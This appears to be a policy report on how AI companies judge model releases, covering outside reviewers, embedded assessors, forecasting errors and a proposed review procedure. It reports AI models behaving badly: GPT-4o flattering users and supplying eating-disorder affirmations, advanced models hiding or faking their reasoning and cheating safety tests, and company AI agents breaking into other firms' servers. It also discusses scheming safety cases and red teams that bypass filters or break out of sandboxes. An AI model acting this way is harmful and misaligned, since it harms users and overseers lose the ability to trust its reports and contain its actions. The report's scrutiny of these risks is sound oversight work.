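Both companies have red teams, but they mostly attack the safeguards. Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could get round its filters on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people who find ways to do this. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared the system with bounties it had run between April and September 2026 and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models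 try to break out of its isolated research environments.

These red-team attacks produce better evidence than an argument between colleagues, because they show whether a filter blocks a request. But they don't test other parts of the company's safety case. Suppose a company argues that a model is safe because its filters work and because its staff don't think it can do dangerous research. A red team can test the filters, but that doesn't establish whether the staff are in a position to know what the model can do.

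None of the companies appears to have published a rule ensuring that staff's written objections to a risk assessment reach the person who decides on the release. OpenAI also lets any employee propose that the company disclose a safety incident, with the Safety Advisory Group making the decision when people disagree, but that rule only covers what to publish after something has gone wrong.

### What outside reviewers have found

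Outsiders have reviewed a company's argument that a model's risk is low, as well as its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small and poorly worded, and that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. If none of 15 employees surveyed says a model can do a certain job, for example, up to 18 percent of all employees could still plausibly say it can. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, before it automated all of it.

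METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including results from METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its report did not give good enough reasons for thinking so. A company that judges its reviews only by whether disaster followed would miss this weakness in the report.

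The review also came about three months after the report. METR's reviews of the August report, which covered models from mid-July, appeared on 20 October and 5 November. Reviews this late can improve the next report but can't influence the release. Outsiders test some models earlier. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, and that for GPT-5 these covered subjects such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. But these testers measure particular abilities, and OpenAI must still work out what the results imply for the risk of releasing the model.

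### Access, questions, publication and delay

The terms for outside reviewers changed considerably in late 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of the company's argument about misalignment, was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but did neither.

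On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what the six-member team publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive material (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

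A month later OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| | METR's October review at Anthropic | METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | The internal risk report | Similar to an employee's | A secure environment at OpenAI's offices |
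| Choice of questions | Anthropic's argument set the subject | METR can look beyond the company's report | OpenAI and each assessor agree on the scope |
| Right to publish | Anthropic could veto or redact | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and request delays |
| Power to delay a release | None | None announced | None announced |

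The improvement in access is large, because an assessor who can open the original records doesn't have to rely on the company's summary of them. This deals with one of the failures on the Nimrod, where the reviewers did not know how many hazards BAE had left unresolved. OpenAI's agreed scopes are more restrictive, since an assessor who finds something worrying just outside the scope may have to ask permission to pursue it. The scopes could also help a small team by limiting the number of dangers it tries to cover.

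The right to publish is less useful if the company can remove the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing, so readers at least know that the published evidence is incomplete.

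*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a security incident at OpenAI, adds that if assessors publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful assessor from a friendly one, and companies will be free to choose the friendly one.

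Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, so it meets the second condition more strictly than Norway's consultants do. It does accept free access to the models. That access may matter more to METR than money, because METR would have little to assess without it and the company can take it away.

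SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also calls METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

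The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced METR's access, and the absence of a veto answers a small part of its argument. The point about authority still stands. Despite the social ties, METR has published criticism that a friend might have preferred to send privately, including criticism of the error in the survey. It is harder to know whether METR would be as frank if a bad verdict could prevent a major Anthropic release, because so far it has agreed with the company that the risks it reviewed were low.

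### Comments and independent estimates

Most of this outside work comments on an argument the company has already made, but METR also makes its own assessments. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the four companies. This is the nearest any outsider has come to an independent estimate in the Pentagon's sense, and METR used the same approach at competing companies. However, the report covered internal use over a single month, not the release of a particular model.

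In one case, METR and Anthropic produced different estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI development. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate at which its models' capabilities improve. The public version of the company's August report described a significant speed-up that fell short of doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

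METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

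Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the judgement uncertain. METR's review doesn't fully explain the change, since an earlier version of the filing had already warned that Anthropic might soon meet the threshold.

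The two numbers were so close that the dispute was about how to describe them. With a yes-or-no threshold of two, 1.97 counts as "no" and 2.03 as "yes", although no one can measure the speed of research that precisely. A board member who had read only the August report would have read that the factor was below two, but not that it might be above.

METR's figure also wasn't fully independent, because it came from Anthropic's data, much as the Pentagon's cost group used to start from a military service's own estimate. METR can avoid this now that it has its own access to Anthropic's systems, though it will still depend on the company for records of how fast past research went.

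No outsider appears to have published its own probability of serious harm from releasing a particular model. Anthropic and METR mostly describe risk in words such as "low", "very low" and "somewhat unlikely", which can hide big disagreements. Suppose a disaster requires three independent safeguards to fail, and everyone agrees each failure is "unlikely". A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 10 percent will put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, while one who takes it to mean 30 percent will put it at 27 in 1,000.

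Cotra thinks companies' claims are still too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that assessors should concentrate on producing new evidence. Although a probability based on very little evidence could give a false impression of precision, even a rough range would show where the company and its assessors disagree. They could both miss that disagreement if they used a word like "low".

### What governments ask for

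In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

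Unlike an embedded assessor, the government can therefore keep a model off the market. But officials use this power case by case, so a company preparing a release can't easily plan for it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are using it well. Under the Norwegian rules, by contrast, an agency knows before it starts what the reviewers will examine. Anthropic says that companies signing the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

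The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to report on a powerful model's risks to the EU's AI Office when they put it on the market. It also asks for outside evaluation in many cases. OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to show how it complies. Under the EU rules, OpenAI has to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Unlike a road, a model can gain new abilities after release, so OpenAI also has to revise a report if further training changes what the model can do.

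California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The act doesn't require anyone to approve the release. The part most relevant to excessive optimism may be its protection for staff who work on safety. Companies must give these staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally, and must pass the reports on to directors and officers at least every three months. This is the nearest thing to a compulsory record of dissent, but it doesn't cover ordinary doubts about whether a risk assessment is too optimistic.

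### The dismissals at OpenAI

Pre-mortems and embedded assessors both depend on employees being willing to say what they know. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared or with whom.

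The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems easy to monitor and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

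The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and the accounts are more compatible than they seem. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute about how staff may work with outside evaluators. Someone could break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an evaluator, and a company could enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose work it found inconvenient.

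Which account is true may not matter much to the colleagues who remain. An engineer deciding whether to tell METR about a weakness in a safeguard can't see the investigation's findings. The engineer knows only that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs and that one of them attributes this to how he talked to METR, so keeping quiet is the safer choice. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had already made people less willing to disagree openly. They are not neutral, and nobody has published a measurement of this effect. An outsider would have trouble detecting it anyway, because an engineer who says nothing leaves no record.

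OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors, published five weeks later, include sections on discussions with employees and on resolving disputes. Clear rules on what staff may tell an assessor without first asking a manager could undo some of the damage. If every conversation needs clearance, assessors will mostly hear what the company is comfortable sharing, even if they have good access to its computers.

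## Where AI forecasts and release judgements have been wrong

Outside assessors and outspoken employees can improve a release decision only if the company would otherwise get it wrong, and the direction of the error matters. A road agency is optimistic if it expects a road to be cheap. Optimism is harder to identify with AI, because people who expect slow progress may sound pessimistic but also tend to expect less danger. A company can misjudge what a model can do, how well the safeguards will hold, or how much harm will follow a release, and these errors can add up or partly cancel out.

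### Forecasts of capability

Most forecasters outside the AI companies have underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer, but their forecasts were still too low, as were those of Todd, who had expected faster progress than most.

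| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
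| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd reviewed the forecasts one by one, without a formal scoring rule. Five of his own came from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a project that surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. For three of those, the outcome fell within the range he had given. The other two forecasts were much too low.

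The timing of this comparison makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. Todd was writing in October 2026, and four of the five forecasts in the table were for the end of that year. Fast progress can prove a forecast too low before its deadline, but no one can know that it was too high until the deadline passes. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still prove too high. However, timing can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath.

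Todd attributes many of the low forecasts to forecasters doubting that a recent acceleration would last or treating progress as a straight line. Suppose a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in six months. Someone who expects another 2 points every six months will predict 10 percent after eighteen more months, while someone who expects the score to keep doubling will predict 32 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four were about AI, and the table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

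| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. But the same advances in AI probably drove all of them, so this was closer to one big surprise than four. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did.

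*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two earlier contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, organised in 2021 and 2022. Forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark scores in those too. The paper concludes that organisations base deployment decisions on forecasts that are too low, but the contests don't show this, because their questions were about benchmarks, not about any company's decisions.

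People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts from 421 people, most of them fairly new to working in AI and expecting rapid progress, with results at the end of 2025. Because that date was fixed, the comparison avoids the problem with Todd's timing. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. The forecast for a software repair test was too high, at 88 percent against an actual score of 81.

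The forecasters did well partly because they had recent news. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median forecast of the FrontierMath score made before OpenAI announced its o3 model was lower than the score o3 had already reached before 2025 began. Forecasts made after the announcement were much higher.

The group did worse on some of the questions that matter most for safety. It expected AI to solve 62 percent of the problems on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, but AI solved 82 percent. It also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rating from "medium" to "high", which OpenAI did.

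#### Company leaders

The leaders of AI companies have tended to err the other way. Todd found them slightly too optimistic about the speed of progress, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled forecasts as wrong, including Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are unlikely to be typical, and it grades a forecast that comes true six months late the same as one that never comes true.

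The AI Futures Project also graded its own work, *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace depicted. Yet even this scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. According to Todd, it had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

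If company leaders expect dangerous abilities earlier than they arrive, underestimating capability may not be their companies' main problem, since the companies would, if anything, prepare safeguards too soon. However, forecasting rapid progress also helps to attract investors, so a company may not use that forecast to plan its safeguards. A leader can also sincerely believe that the next model will be extremely powerful and that the company will keep it under control, while slightly overestimating the model's power and greatly overestimating the company's control.

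A company preparing a release can test its model, which none of these forecasters could do because they were predicting models that did not exist yet. Their record is therefore better evidence about whether companies will have safeguards ready in time than about whether companies misjudge finished models.

### From capability to harm

A company that wrongly thinks a model can't help with biological weapons will underestimate the harm from releasing it, and may also leave out safeguards the model needs.

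The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* shows how much a wrong forecast of AI capabilities can distort an estimate of risk. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most of the experts thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but tests showed that o3 could already do it by April 2025. Their general estimate was therefore only a fifth of the one they gave for AI with an ability o3 already had.

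The 1.5 percent figure may still be wrong, because it also depends on a judgement about how much a model that does well on a test would help someone in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested something close to this in a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, a few of which had their biological safeguards removed. Among those with AI, 5.2 percent completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

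For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict these results. The median forecast was 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 40 and 30 percent. When the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

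If the two groups were about the same size, the percentages mean about four people succeeded with AI and five without. These numbers are too small to rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances, but they do rule out a success rate near 27 percent. Newer models may also help more. But the trial shows that experts can underestimate AI's test scores and still overestimate what people can do with it. A reviewer who corrected only for the underestimated test scores would have raised the estimated risk fivefold, and the trial results soon afterwards were a reason to lower it.

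#### Was OpenAI too cautious?

Given the trial's results, OpenAI may also have been too cautious when it raised its biological and chemical risk rating to "high" in 2025. A model could receive that rating for giving meaningful help to someone with basic training who wanted to create a biological or chemical weapon. If AI didn't help novices in the laboratory, the lower rating may have been correct.

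The evidence isn't strong enough to say the rating was too high. Active Site studied novices, while OpenAI's definition covers people with some training, who might make better use of the advice. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released after the models in the trial, met the definition. Laboratory work is also only one part of creating a weapon. If the rating was too high, the main harm would be that the extra safeguards blocked legitimate scientific questions, which the trial did not measure.

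#### Estimates of safeguards

Forecasts of how well safeguards will hold have almost no track record. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also estimated the annual risk of a major epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put it at 1.25 percent, or 0.4 percent if AI companies made their models hard to trick and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

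These answers can't show whether the safeguards would work, because the survey told people to assume they were in place. An AI company also controls only one of the two safeguards. If it used the 0.4 percent figure to justify a release before governments had passed the screening law, it would be counting a safeguard that did not exist.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In one exchange described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so dangerous replies to one user in 10,000 would have reached 50,000 people a week.

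OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One trained the model to produce answers that users would mark with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, the company ran several kinds of test:

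- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update.
- Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.
- Experts who spent time talking to the model raised some doubts. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

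OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the testers specifically reported it. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether users were pleased, and training had already rewarded the model partly for pleasing them. A flattering model would do well at both. The two results therefore shared the same flaw and were not independent evidence, just as two cost estimates are not independent when one borrows its assumptions from the other.

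The testers' doubts were vague, but they were more valuable than they seemed because they came from a different source, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of faulty updates and 40 percent of good ones. When testers feel uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is then 18 percent. If they felt uneasy about only 10 percent of good updates, it would be 47 percent. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how strong this warning was at the time.

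The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, but did not mention the testers or the decision to overrule their doubts. Willison (2025), a software blogger, called this explanation "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Someone who read only the first might have concluded that OpenAI needed better data, but the second shows that it also needed to give more weight to evidence it already had.

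OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was people's judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes and their known limitations. These promises address the right failures, but a company under pressure to launch would still have to decide how much concern should block a release.

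This favourable judgement proved wrong because OpenAI misjudged how the model would behave with people who wanted reassurance. The error had little to do with capability, since OpenAI knew how well the model could write and reason.

### Disagreement inside the companies

Anthropic's August 2026 judgement on whether AI had doubled the pace of its progress is harder to score. The company changed its public position by November, which suggests that it had underestimated the speedup, but the private version of the August report had already allowed for a more than twofold speedup.

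A company's published judgement may also hide a wide range of views among its staff. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

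Much of the concern was about whether anyone could trust the safety tests. Developers reward models for passing tests, and a more capable model may find better ways to cheat. Researchers used to rely on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but people told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. If so, a good result on a safety test is weaker evidence of safety when the model is more capable, and a company that gives it the same weight as before will be too confident.

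Neither company denied that staff had these doubts. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed the start of one recent model's training to improve security.

Past incidents support Anthropic's point about internal models. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. A careful decision about public release would have come too late to prevent the hack.

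The article is good evidence of disagreement, but it can't show how common each view is, because the people who spoke to Mills were not a random sample of staff. Worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Their concern also doesn't show that the companies' release decisions were too optimistic, because the models in question had not been released. Anthropic's pause on new advanced models, which became public six days later, suggests that its management shared at least some of the concern.

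### Gaps in the record

Outsiders learned about the GPT-4o mistake because a huge number of people used the model and could see the fault. If an update had made ChatGPT's medical advice slightly worse, users might never have noticed. Excessive caution is even harder to see, because when a company holds back a model, the people who would have benefited don't know what they missed.

The known cases therefore can't show how often companies are too optimistic about a release, or whether they are more often too cautious. But they do show that a favourable judgement can still be wrong after several kinds of testing.

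In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurately participants answered short-term questions and how high they thought the long-term risks were. A good record of predicting benchmark scores is therefore little reason to trust someone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

Companies could help by publishing numerical forecasts before a release, such as the chance that users will find a way round a certain safeguard within a month, but few do. Outsiders have tried to forecast the companies' own risk ratings instead, but a company can change what it rates. The survey that Epoch AI analysed asked whether OpenAI's rating for persuasion, a model's power to change people's minds, would rise to "high" during 2025. The median forecast was 40 percent, but OpenAI removed the category in April, so nobody could score the answers.

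## How the practices could be adapted to AI release decisions

An AI company could use all three practices before a release, since each gives the decision maker something different. The order matters, because people who have heard one estimate tend to stay close to it. One workable procedure has six steps. The evidence for each comes mostly from other settings, such as weapons programmes, road projects and groups of students, and nobody has tested the whole sequence on AI releases.

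### A procedure in six steps

#### 1. The company records its forecasts

Before any review begins, the team responsible for the model writes down numerical forecasts, each with a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true. A statement that the risk of misuse is "low" can't be scored, so the team might instead forecast a 15 percent chance that an outsider will publish a working way round the cyberattack filter within 30 days. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that numbers also make it easier to find where people disagree. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Claude Opus 4.6 could complete.

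The forecasts need clear definitions, because without them two people could give very different probabilities while expecting the same events. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers don't share. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that the safety case didn't define "severe harm". They had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident.

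#### 2. An outside team makes its own estimate

The outside team gets the test results, the records of internal use and access to the model, but not the company's forecasts or its conclusion. It files its own forecasts on the same questions before the two sides talk. This keeps the team from anchoring on the company's number, as the Pentagon's cost analysts may have done when they started from a service's estimate. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest that reviewers judge the residual risk, and decide which parts of a safety case are weakest, before they read the developer's assessment.

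The company still chooses what goes into the file and could leave out tests that went badly, so the outside team has to be able to ask for more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators get any information they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing.

Both sides may change their estimates once they talk, so someone should keep the originals to show which side changed its estimate. The Pentagon's published figures leave this out.

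#### 3. Staff explain an imagined failure

Meanwhile, people who know the model well hold a pre-mortem. They imagine that it is 90 days after the release and the company has had to withdraw the model. Before any leader gives a view, each person writes down possible reasons alone and sends them to someone outside the release team, who removes the names. Klein's procedure is not anonymous, but the dismissals at OpenAI may have given staff a reason to want anonymity. Removing names will not always hide who wrote what, because in a team of eight, everyone may know who worries about a particular filter.

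Each participant has to include at least one cause within the company's control and say what the company could do about it now. This requirement is there because, in the online experiments, people blamed imagined failures on outside causes and took no more action than anyone else. Before the GPT-4o update, "our testers felt uneasy and we launched anyway" would have pointed to something OpenAI could change, while "users enjoyed the flattery" would have been true but of little use. Nobody has tested whether this instruction solves the problem.

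The reasons for failure that a pre-mortem produces should lead to new questions and tests rather than directly change the forecasts, because a pre-mortem lowers confidence whether or not it was too high. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) already recommended pre-mortems for AI projects and compared them to military wargames.

#### 4. A panel attacks the safety case

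The panel spends several days studying the full safety case and the reasons for failure listed in the pre-mortem, writes a case against release, and then questions the people who wrote the safety case. The panel should include someone who already doubts that the model is ready, because real dissenters stimulate more thought than people assigned to argue against release.

The review of DeepMind's safety case shows what such an attack can find. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it was as good as the best humans at acting unnoticed and understood its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short. Barrett and colleagues looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. One was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Another was in 2012, when faulty code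 at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

These were accidents, so they don't show how easily a model could do the same on purpose. But they suggest that a model with access to an important system might not need to be stealthy, and more tests of stealth would not have addressed that objection.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes outside reviewers of a missile defence system who discovered that it might launch by accident. The reviewers had set out to show that the system was unsafe. Someone involved partly credited the discovery to their lack of bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

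A determined critic can find something wrong with almost any safety case, so the panel also has to say which objections should affect the decision. METR already sorts its objections into minor, significant and critical, where critical means severe enough that METR disagrees with the main conclusion. It found several significant issues in Anthropic's sabotage report but no critical ones.

#### 5. The decision maker answers in writing

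The company decides beforehand how far apart the two estimates must be for the disagreement to go to the decision maker, for instance when one is at least three times the other. The decision maker receives both estimates and the panel's main objections in the critics' own words, then writes down which estimate to use and why. The board's safety committee gets a copy.

The main reason for this step is that Pentagon officials so often budgeted at the service's figure despite a warning.

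AI companies, too, publish few responses to evaluators' findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 179 findings by outside evaluators that pointed to a significant risk. It found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86 percent). Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so the share they ignored may be lower. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt and how they plan to do so.

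An executive could still write "we considered this and disagree" under every objection. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest checking whether decision makers understand a safety case well enough to explain, challenge and revise it, and to reason and make predictions from it. They have devised tests for this but not yet tried them.

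#### 6. Someone outside the release team scores the forecasts

After 30 days, 90 days and a year, the scorer compares every forecast with what happened. This gives the company feedback it mostly lacks now, and shows whether its estimates have been too optimistic or too cautious. The scorer also has to grade the outside team, because a reviewer who says 8 percent about everything may look careful but doesn't help the company tell a dangerous release from a safe one.

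### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The developer and an outside reviewer each estimate the chance that, within 90 days, criminals will use the model to break into an organisation's network and cause at least $100 million of damage. The developer says 2 percent and the reviewer says 8 percent. The chief executive asks both teams for the assumptions behind their numbers.

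| Assumption | Developer | Reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capable criminal groups that try to use the model | 20 | 16 |
| Chance that a group gets round the safeguards | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that a group that gets round them causes a serious incident | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of serious incidents | 0.02 | 0.08 |

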